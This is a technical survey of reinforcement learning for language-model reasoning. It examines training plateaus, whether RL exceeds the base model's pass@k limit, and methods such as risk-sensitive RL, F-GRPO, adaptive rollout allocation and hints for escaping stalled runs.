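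Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs of progress in failed responses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 mathematics problems for ten steps, and compared failures on problems the model soon solved with failures on problems it continued to miss. The model's uncertainty about its next token in the first fifth of a response, relative to the response as a whole, was higher in failures on the problems it soon solved.

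When a model first solves a training problem, it could be a sign that training will soon succeed, but the model may already have been able to solve that problem occasionally. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was correct, and continued training twice from the same checkpoint with different random samples. In the continuation that the paper labels "good", an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went the other way. In the other continuation, the numbers were about 118 and 103. Because so many problems moved in both directions, many of the changes were probably luck. The "good" continuation had more first successes but a smaller net gain, and Zhu and colleagues say that their summary statistics are not calibrated predictors of success.

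Another option is to look inside the model. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B at 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. At the final answer token, a classifier could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. On the reasoning steps, it did little better than chance. But accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, so there was no plateau to examine. The same method could be much more informative on checkpoints from a run like DELTA's.

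The reward curve is a poor place to look for early signs of a jump. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a test of how well language models predict training runs, found that reward curves are hard to forecast and that logged numbers alone are little help in predicting failure. Records of the model's behaviour may be more useful. In a search agent that Verma trained, the number of searches per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Although this was a collapse rather than a jump, it shows that a model's strategy can change before its reward does.

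A model can lose skill as well as gain it while the curve stays flat, as happened in the failed chest-game runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. For DELTA, the success rate alone would be informative if the researchers pooled it over many steps and plotted it on a logarithmic scale. A hundred steps contain 76,800 rollouts, enough to expect about eight successes at a rate of 0.01 percent. A steady rise would point to ordinary learning from rare successes. If the line stayed level until just before the jump, a chance discovery or progress in some hidden skill would be more likely.

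## Does a plateau mean the base model's limit has been reached?

More often, a run improves quickly and then flattens, unlike the runs in the previous section, which improved only after a flat start. Yue and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning doesn't take a model beyond what its base model can already do. If so, a plateau could mean that training has reached the base model's limit, but it could also come from the training method or from stopping too early.

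In this debate, the base model's limit is the set of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's rare successes common, the model will stop improving once it reliably solves every problem in that set.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions while raising the number of attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues had released most of the trained versions. Yue and colleagues tested both versions on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts each.

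The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models from other groups, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

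A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and training raises this to 80 percent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 40 percent and the base model 2 percent. With more attempts, the trained model can never get past 50 percent, while the base model reaches that level at about 35 attempts and 92 percent at 128.

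Yue and colleagues also followed one run over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores are in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
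| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell throughout training. But the base model does not always overtake the trained model when both get many attempts. On MATH-500, the trained model was still slightly ahead at 256 attempts after 150 steps, 97.2 to 96.2 percent, and fell behind only later.

The table also weakens the idea that the run flattened because it had reached the base model's limit. Yue and colleagues' results do suggest a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can reach, but if that ceiling is the 69.1 percent of new problems that the base model can solve in 256 attempts, the run levelled off about 41 points below it. They tried six training algorithms, and all of them left a gap of more than 40 points.

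In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew many more samples, with 4,096 or 8,192 per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. For each problem, they recorded whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither ever found the answer.

| Trained model | Both solve it | Only the trained model | Only the base model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
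| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

All five trained models lost more problems than they gained. Some of these changes are luck, because a model may solve a very hard problem in one batch of samples and miss it in the next. But if training had not changed the success rates, luck would produce about as many gains as losses. Luck could explain the Phi model's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

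### Does longer training help?

ProRL, the recipe behind the first two rows, is also the main evidence for the opposing view. According to Yao and colleagues, its developers at NVIDIA argue that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for about 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. Several measures kept the policy from settling too early. For example, ProRL penalises it for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but periodically replaces that copy with a more recent one.

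Wu and colleagues found gains from ProRL on a few puzzles, including one that asks the model to colour a graph with 20 points. Overall, version 2, which trained for longer than version 1, solved 12 more of the problems that the base model missed, but it also missed 12 more of the problems that the base model solved.

Scores under ProRL eventually levelled off too. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the 3,000-step model with the same recipe. After 535 more steps, its mathematics score had risen only from 61.7 to 62.0 and its logic-puzzle score from 61.3 to 61.5. They then restarted from the same 3,000-step model with 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, and the two scores rose to 63.0 and 63.1. These gains are small, and some benchmarks improved under neither recipe, but they show that the plateau depended at least partly on the sampling used in training.

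### The two-stage account

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages, similar to those in the three-option example from the third section. In the first, a common good response gains probability, while a better but rare one gains almost none or even loses some. In the second, the common response has little left to gain, and probability gradually moves to the better one.

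A response counts as within the model's reach if its probability is above 1/k, where k is the number of attempts. The three-option example shows why this definition can make one long run look like several different results. The table gives the chance of picking the best option at least once in 100 attempts.

| Point in training | Probability of the best option | Chance of at least one in 100 attempts |
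|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 63% |
| After the first hundred or so updates | 3% | 95% |
| After about 2,000 updates | 0.4% | 33% |
| End | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

After 2,000 updates, a researcher would conclude that training had narrowed what the policy can do, but by the end of training they would conclude the opposite.

This account holds only if the rare response earns more reward than the common one. When a single problem is graded right or wrong and the common response is always correct, the reward is already at its maximum, so training does not favor a rare response that is also correct. The second stage can therefore matter only where the common strategy sometimes fails, for instance when it works on some problems and a rarer strategy works on more.

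Yao and colleagues demonstrated the two stages in small simulations. Their experiments with language models are less direct, but they show that the base model doesn't always win at large k. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH with GRPO matched its base model on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts, where both solved 46.7 percent of the problems, and beat it on AIME 2024 by 73.3 to 66.7 percent. Training with a variant of GRPO that learns only from the below-average responses in each group raised the AIME 2025 score to 66.7 percent, or 20 of the 30 problems, compared with 14 for the base model.

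### Problems that defeat 1,024 attempts

Given enough attempts, base models solve almost every problem in the usual benchmarks, so these benchmarks leave little room to measure whether training has taught a model anything new. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that avoids this problem. They started with 53,682 problems from two training collections and removed those whose answers an automatic grader could easily mark wrongly. They then discarded the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, took a random sample of the rest, and kept those for which a much stronger model confirmed the answer. Finally, they tested a range of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, giving each model 1,024 attempts at every remaining problem.

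The resulting set has 181 problems that at least one of the 11 base models failed every time, including 41 that all 11 failed. They are ordinary school competition problems, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10 for people. Each trained model is tested only on the problems that its own base model failed, so every problem it solves counts as newly solved.

| Base model | Trained model | Method | Problems the base model failed | Solved after training |
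|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | ProRL, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | ProRL, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Imitating a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
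| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Imitating a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

The lowest figures are close to what luck alone could produce. A base model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average has an 81 percent chance of failing all 1,024. Given another 1,024 attempts without further training, it would have a 19 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. A second batch of attempts from each base model would show how much of the 5 to 10 percent is due to luck.

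Skywork-OR1's 21 percent is harder to dismiss. Its training used a higher sampling temperature and a mechanism to keep its output varied, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues think may have helped it explore. But it also started from a larger model than the others, so the comparison can't show whether the training method or the model's size explains the result.

After training on long solutions written by a more capable model, the Qwen3 models solved most of the problems that their base models had failed. The training setups differ too much for a precise comparison with reinforcement learning. Still, these two base models can't have failed those problems for lack of capacity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning probably fails to find good solutions, and that the models could learn from such solutions if it found them.

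### Why the same results support both sides

In Wu and colleagues' counts, ProRL version 2 lost 175 of the 2,563 problems its base model could solve, or 6.8 percent, and gained 48 of the 841 its base model missed, or 5.7 percent. These rates are similar, but the total number of solvable problems fell, as Wu and colleagues report, because there were about three times as many problems to lose as to gain. For each model, MATH-Beyond contains only problems the base model missed, so it can show gains but no losses.

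As with DELTA's starting model, no number of failures can show that a success rate is zero. After 1,024 failures, the rate could still be about 1 in 340, and after 8,192, about 1 in 2,700. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so its success rate on a solvable problem is never zero. Wu and colleagues therefore count an answer as within reach only if its probability is above a small threshold, which they set based on the number of samples.

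Suppose training raises a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 50 percent. Someone who thinks of the base model as the limit can say that training made an existing solution common. Someone who disagrees can say that the model gained an ability, because nobody would have found the solution by sampling in practice. They disagree only about what to call the change. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they define the limit by what the base model can solve in a realistic number of attempts. DELTA is a counterexample under that definition, because its model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to nearly 100 percent. The theoretical coverage bounds in the fourth section don't settle the disagreement, because a rare solution can still be found under them, though it takes many attempts.

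Lucky answers also inflate scores at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 12 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts, a 64 percent chance in 1,024 and a more than 99.9 percent chance in 8,192. Language models don't guess evenly, but luck still makes it hard to interpret a striking result from Wu and colleagues, in which the base model solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with 8,192 attempts at each, while ProRL solved 25.

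Multiple-choice tests are a worse measure of a model's limit because a model can guess the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, Yao and colleagues found that the base model reached 100 percent at 256 attempts and the GRPO model 90.6 percent. Random guessing would also reach almost 100 percent with that many attempts. The GRPO model probably scored lower because it kept giving the same wrong answer to some questions, so its score is weak evidence of what it could work out.

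To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the same was true of five of the six hard problems they could judge. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole pattern at a few hundred attempts, but it makes results at several thousand attempts much less reliable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite work in which reinforcement learning looks better because a success counts only when the reasoning is also correct.

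### Plateaus caused by the training schedule

Some plateaus are caused by the learning rate schedule rather than the base model's limit. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 600 steps, and the run appeared to level off. They traced this to their schedule, which gradually reduced the learning rate towards zero, so the model had almost stopped changing. They report that accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408 when they restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate.

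That score ignores formatting, so the gain should reflect better mathematics, but the evidence is thin. The detailed results list 0.300 as the base model's score, although a separate measurement of the model after the short run gave a similar 0.308. The published confidence intervals also imply a test of only about 120 problems, so the gain would be about 13 problems, which could still be chance.

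Formatting explains much of the early rise in this experiment. When Du and colleagues counted only correct answers in the right format, the score rose from 0.050 to 0.408, because the share of validly formatted responses rose from 11 to 98 percent. About 86 percent of the total strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps, and most of it concerned formatting. A reward curve can therefore climb quickly while a model learns to format its answers, then flatten once it has learned to do so, even if its mathematics is still slowly improving.

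In a separate test, Du and colleagues examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model had given only its single most likely answer to each. When they drew 64 samples per problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

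This supports Yue and colleagues' view of where ordinary gains come from. But the base model already solved these problems in almost a quarter of single attempts, so we can't tell from this test whether longer training would have helped with problems that it solves once in 10,000 attempts. The test also used a different model from the experiment with the extended run, so the two results don't contradict each other.

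### Failures that survive more data

More data doesn't always end a plateau. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, and its score levelled off after 120 steps. Neither training for longer nor increasing the number of problems from 4,000 to 32,000 improved the score significantly. The best trained model still failed all four attempts on 29 percent of its training problems.

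Four attempts are too few to call a problem unsolvable. In their next, more informative test, the researchers showed the model its failed solutions, along with one of three kinds of feedback, and asked it to try again.

| Feedback on the failed solution | Failed problems the model then solved |
|---|---|
| The solution is incorrect | 7.1% |
| The solution is incorrect, and here is the right answer | 6.9% |
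| A step-by-step critique written by a model | 55.4% |

The first row shows that trying again rarely worked, so luck explains only a small part of the 55 percent. With a critique, the model could solve over half the problems on which it had stalled. But the critique supplied information that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't contain. The result shows that the model could still learn from these problems, but not that reinforcement learning with the original reward would have taught it to solve them.

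### Losing a good response during training

A run can also stall because training has removed an ability that the base model had. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even when the base model is good. The paper's example has one prompt, each response has its own adjustable score, and the base model gives the best responses a total probability of at least one in six. Drawing 25 responses from the base model and keeping the best would succeed 99 percent of the time.

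Plain policy gradient with exact gradients does far worse. The average reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best responses shrinks until they have almost no influence on the gradient. Reaching an average reward within ε of the maximum then takes at least on the order of

(1 / (α√ε)) · exp(c/√ε)

updates, where α is the learning rate and c a positive constant. Making ε four times smaller doubles the exponent, which squares the exponential factor. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. It resembles the three-option trap, but there the best option started at only 1 percent. It also needs no chain of decisions, unlike the exponential waits that Li and colleagues proved.

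A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the best responses have become extremely rare. Huang and colleagues show that a stronger penalty works if the trainer keeps resetting the reference copy to the latest policy, as ProRL does from time to time. Each round then allows only a small improvement, but the improvements add up.

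The example needs more than two levels of reward. With a right-or-wrong reward on a single prompt, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. The theorem is relevant to mathematics problems if its responses stand for strategies with different success rates. It also describes a worst case, and nobody has shown anything so extreme in a real language model. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent, a change in the same direction but far milder.

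When a run stalls, the theory suggests checking whether the base model can still solve problems that the trained model now fails, with the same number of samples and some protection against lucky guesses. If it can, training has lost some of the base model's ability, and the plateau is below the base model's limit. Yue and colleagues' run fails this check, because after 450 steps the trained model could solve about 42 fewer of the 821 new problems than its base model, with 256 attempts at each.

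### What new mathematics can tell us

In 2026, frontier models solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written down those solutions before, so systems trained in this way can do more than repeat solutions from their training data.

These results don't show which stage of training supplied the ability. A frontier system combines pre-training on huge amounts of text, imitation of good solutions, extensive reinforcement learning, and often many attempts with a way to check them. Suppose a base model finds a certain proof once in ten million attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to once in a thousand. In several thousand attempts, the trained model will probably find the proof and the base model almost certainly won't. Yue and colleagues could still say that the proof was within the base model's distribution, and Yao and colleagues could say that training brought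 it within reach.

The published comparisons don't cover such systems. The models that Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and those in MATH-Beyond had at most 8 billion. To attribute a new proof to reinforcement learning, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. For a proof this rare, even thousands of failed attempts would leave the base model's success rate uncertain.

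## Can a better algorithm or more sampling rescue a stalled run?

A better algorithm can help when the model rarely produces correct answers, but it has little signal to learn from when the model produces none. Prakash and Buvanesh tested the second case on the star-graph task from the first section, comparing ordinary policy gradient with three methods designed to learn more from sparse rewards.

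The prompt lists the graph's links as pairs of numbered nodes, and the model reasons step by step before it writes the path. The hard graphs have ten branches of ten nodes, so a model that picked a branch at random and followed it without a mistake would be right one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was never right in training, so it evidently couldn't follow a long branch reliably. Solving the task consistently also requires backtracking from a wrong branch and trying the next one.

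A run had up to 1,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and five rollouts per prompt, or at most 160,000 rollouts in total. If all 160,000 failed, the model's success rate could still be about 1 in 53,000, but a model that never samples a success learns the same amount as one that can't succeed at all.

### Why four methods failed

The first method, Dr. GRPO, gave every rollout an advantage of zero, since every reward was zero.

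VinePPO tries to improve credit assignment, meaning how the reward is shared out among the steps of a response. It computes a separate advantage for each step:

A(step) = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

V is the share of fresh continuations from that point that reach the right answer, and the researchers estimated each V from three samples. When no continuation succeeds, the advantage is 0 − 0 = 0.

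Progress rewards use the same difference, but a second model, called the prover, writes the continuations. The standard prover takes the best of four attempts by the base model, but these also failed here. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers that could solve 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs. With these provers, about 50 and 60 percent of steps had a non-zero advantage, yet the policy still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers worked too differently from the policy. Noise may also have contributed. If a prover succeeds half the time both before and after a step, two success rates estimated from three continuations each will differ by chance 69 percent of the time.

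The fourth method trains the model to succeed at least once in N attempts, in the hope of getting more varied responses. If f is the probability that one attempt fails, the method multiplies the push from a failed response by

N(1 − fᴺ⁻¹) / (1 − fᴺ)

With N = 8, this weight is always between 7 and 8. When every response fails, the pushes cancel out on average, but each batch still gives the model a large random push. Here too, the model began repeating characters. Limiting this weight and penalising movement away from the base model made training more stable, but the model still didn't learn the task.

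All four methods did solve the three-branch graphs from the first section, and VinePPO needed fewer steps there than Dr. GRPO. This makes a simple bug less likely, although Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods.

### Which easier problems helped

The researchers then went back to plain Dr. GRPO and mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportions.

| Easier graphs added | Did the model learn the hard graphs? | What happened |
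|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No | It explored two branches and then answered |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No | It looked up a direct link and never backtracked |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes | It reached about 85% on the hard graphs |
| All three kinds | Yes | Its training reward reached 1.0 |

A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes could already solve about 65 percent of the hard ones. It had therefore learned a method that carried over, and the hard graphs could provide a gradient once the model started to solve some of them. The two unhelpful kinds of graph rewarded shortcuts that work only on easy graphs. Since it is hard to tell in advance which problems will transfer, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding all the easier ones available. That advice fits the theory in the seventh section, in which plateaus are shorter when problems are closely spaced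 in difficulty.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) note in a blog post that they tried only this one task. Results on mathematics are less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, then replaced half of them with problems it solved 30 to 60 percent of the time. The easier problems largely kept the model from forgetting how to solve them, but performance on the hard ones fell slightly. Adding still easier problems, with success rates of 60 to 90 percent, didn't help and sometimes made results worse. The total stayed at 5,000, so a developer who adds easier problems without removing hard ones might do better.

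### Giving rare successes more weight

When a few rollouts do succeed, the trainer can make them count for more. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward on a prompt with

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · r)]

When β is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the best reward the policy can get. The advantage of a response becomes

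(1/β) · (exp(β · r) / E[exp(β · r)] − 1)

If all rewards are zero, this is still zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula simplifies to the ordinary policy gradient for the prompt multiplied by

w(p) = (e^β − 1) / (β · (1 + p(e^β − 1)))

At β = 2, the multiplier is about 3.2 for a prompt the model almost never solves and 0.43 for one it almost always solves. In the one-prompt policy from the second section, learning from a very low success rate would therefore be about three times as fast, but the learning time would still grow like 1/p0.

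Jiang and colleagues also show that the method can escape a worse strategy. They started a policy near an option with reward 0.6, when the best of 100 options had reward 1.0. Runs with the ordinary gradient stayed at 0.6, while runs with β of 4 or more reached 1.0. But this example depends on graded rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, w(p) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it can't favour a rare strategy over a common one on that prompt. The delight gate from the third section can, because its weight depends on how rare each response is. The risk-sensitive method can still help a rare strategy indirectly, by giving more weight to hard prompts on which only that strategy works.

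On six mathematics benchmarks, the method raised pass@32 by about 4 points on average compared with GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@32 rose from 45.3 to 48.3 percent and pass@1 from 26.6 to 28.6 percent. On five of the benchmarks, 8 percent of prompts had no successes under GRPO but some under the method, and the reverse was true for 3 percent. For three of the five models, the method also beat the base model at large numbers of attempts, where GRPO had fallen behind, but it did not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Larger values of β slowed the growth of the training reward, and Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2.

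Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, address a related problem, in which a common correct solution crowds out a rare one. Let μ be the total success rate on a prompt and τ the probability of the rare correct solution. The chance that a group of N rollouts produces an update but doesn't contain the rare solution is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

With μ = 50 percent and τ = 1 percent, the chance that a group strengthens the usual solution without showing the model the rare one is 49 percent for groups of 2, 92 percent for groups of 8, 72 percent for groups of 32 and 8 percent for groups of 256. Commonly used group sizes can therefore be the most likely to have this effect.

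F-GRPO multiplies the advantages in each group by

(1 − k/N)^γ

where k is the number of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. The table compares the strength of the update for one prompt under both methods, using groups of eight.

| Correct rollouts | No division | Risk-sensitive, β = 2 | GRPO | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
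| 7 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

F-GRPO weakens the updates from easier prompts so that they interfere less, rather than strengthening the update from a hard prompt. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, it raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 percent and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6 percent. GRPO reached 70.1 percent pass@256 and 39.2 percent pass@1 with groups of 32, and 75.0 percent pass@256 but only 36.2 percent pass@1 with groups of two. When Plyusov and colleagues added the same weight to two related methods, DAPO and CISPO, pass@256 rose by 3.2 and 3.6 points.

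However, the base model's pass@256 was 70.5 percent, so F-GRPO mostly preserved what GRPO would have lost. Smaller updates may explain much of this, since plain GRPO reached 69.2 percent with a lower learning rate chosen to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates. F-GRPO's weighting made more of a difference on tests outside mathematics, where pass@256 was 55.9 percent with GRPO, 57.9 percent with GRPO at the lower learning rate and 63.3 percent with F-GRPO.

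### Discarding groups that provide no gradient

Dynamic sampling, a technique from the DAPO training recipe, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them. Liu and colleagues, who used it in their BroRL runs, write the condition for keeping a group as

0 < number of correct rollouts < N

Discarding groups that have no gradient and sampling until the batch is full keeps the number of useful groups per update steady, which makes updates less noisy. But the discarded groups contributed nothing to the update, so removing them hardly changes the balance between easy and hard prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 50 percent and the other half 0.1 percent. With groups of 16, only about 1.6 percent of the remaining groups will come from the hard half. If all the prompts were that hard, filling a batch with 32 useful groups would take about 32,000 rollouts,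 and if none could succeed, the batch would never fill.

A trainer can go further and remove prompts that the model always fails. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues against this. Late in one of the paper's GRPO runs, about 20 percent of prompts still produced only wrong answers, and the model can't learn to solve those problems if the trainer removes them.

### What it costs to sample more

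To have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, a trainer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rollouts, which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Success rate | Rollouts for a 95% chance of one success | Chance of a success in a group of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.5% |

The DELTA run in the seventh section took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs to produce 768,000 rollouts. At that speed, producing 30,000 rollouts for one problem would take nearly three hours, and doing the same for 1,000 problems would take almost four months.

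One success is also not nearly enough to learn a problem. If all 30,000 rollouts formed one group, about three would succeed, and GRPO's multiplier for the update would be 0.01. If they formed 3,750 groups of eight, about three groups would contain a success, each with a multiplier of 0.33. If each group had its own update at the same learning rate, the small groups would move the policy about 100 times as far in total as the single large group. A higher learning rate for the large group could make up much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues got the best results by raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which here would make it about 61 times as high.

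In their experiments, the best group size grew with the total compute budget and then levelled off, sooner on hard problems. They explain that very large groups use too much compute on problems that remain unsolved, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems the model can learn to solve. On the problems the base model had failed 128 times, larger groups increased the share solved at least once but lowered the average reward.

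Large groups do make sampling faster, because GPUs can generate many responses to the same prompt efficiently. Liu and colleagues report that groups of 512 nearly doubled the number of responses generated per second compared with groups of 16. That nearly halves the average time per attempt, which helps much more at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 100,000.

### Giving some prompts more rollouts than others

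Uniform groups waste rollouts on prompts that the model always solves. Li and colleagues move these rollouts to other prompts without increasing the total. They start from the expected number of rollouts needed to see both a success and a failure:

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

This is 3 when p is 50 percent and 100 when p is 1 percent. They then choose the group sizes that maximise the sum over all prompts of

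(1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ) · p(1 − p)²

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group, and the second estimates how much an update would raise the success rate. The second factor is largest at p = 1/3 and falls towards zero for very hard prompts. Prompts with no recorded success get only the rollouts left over once the others have enough.

In runs that averaged eight rollouts per prompt, some prompts received as many as 93. For a prompt with a 1 percent success rate, going from eight rollouts to 93 raises the chance of at least one success from 8 to 61 percent. For three of the four models, average benchmark scores were 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than when every prompt received the same number of rollouts. For the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the paper reports a gain of 2.7 points, but the gain calculated from its individual benchmark scores is only about 0.6.

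The method did much less for prompts without any success. At the end, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completely failed 3,596 of the 17,917 training prompts, compared with 3,793 under uniform allocation. It had solved 577 of those 3,596 at least once during training, so those 577 weren't impossible. But when the success rate is 1 in 10,000, even 93 rollouts have less than a 1 percent chance of producing a success.

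More recent work also tends to favour prompts of middling difficulty. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict each prompt's success rate from earlier results on similar prompts, then choose group sizes that minimise the noise in the gradient. For one common training method, RLOO, that makes N − 1 proportional to

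√(p(1 − p))

apart from upper and lower limits on N. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have a success rate of 50 percent, the other half have a rate of 0.1 percent, and the average is eight rollouts per prompt. Without those limits, each of the easier prompts would get about 14 rollouts and each of the harder ones about 2.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and an average of eight rollouts per prompt, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 3.4 to 9.7 percent and pass@32 from 18 to 31 percent. Giving more rollouts to prompts with low predicted accuracy also beat uniform groups, but by less, reaching 6.8 and 25 percent. Results for other models were mixed. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@32 on AIME 2025 fell from 45 to 34 percent, though that is only about three problems.

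*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) avoids predictions by sampling in rounds. Every prompt first gets a few rollouts, and the prompts whose rewards vary most get more in the next round. If a prompt has no success in the first round, its rewards don't vary, so it will usually get no more rollouts in that training step. With four rollouts in the first round, a prompt with a 1 percent success rate has no success 96 percent of the time.

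*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) divides the rollout budget among pairs of problems and strategies. For each problem, the trainer samples a few responses without guidance and a few with each of several strategies named in the prompt, then spends the remaining rollouts on the pairs most likely to provide a useful signal. Unlike the other allocation methods, this can raise the success rate. If naming a strategy raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a 95 percent chance of at least one success would take about 300 rollouts instead of 30,000.

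## How do hints, worked solutions and further pre-training shorten a stall?

The methods in the previous section mostly make better use of the successes a model already has. A trainer can also make success more common by putting part of a solution in the prompt or by teaching the model before reinforcement learning begins. Imitation on 1 percent of the inputs and priming Llama with reasoning habits are both examples of teaching beforehand.

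A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time solves the 20-step problem from the fourth section once in 27,000 attempts. If the prompt contains the first 12 steps as a hint, only eight remain, and the model succeeds once in 60 attempts. About a quarter of groups of 16 attempts then contain a success, compared with one in 1,700 without the hint. Once the model has mastered the last eight steps, only the first 12 are uncertain, and it solves the full problem without a hint about once in 460 attempts. This assumes that the model can still use what it learned when it has to write the first 12 steps itself.

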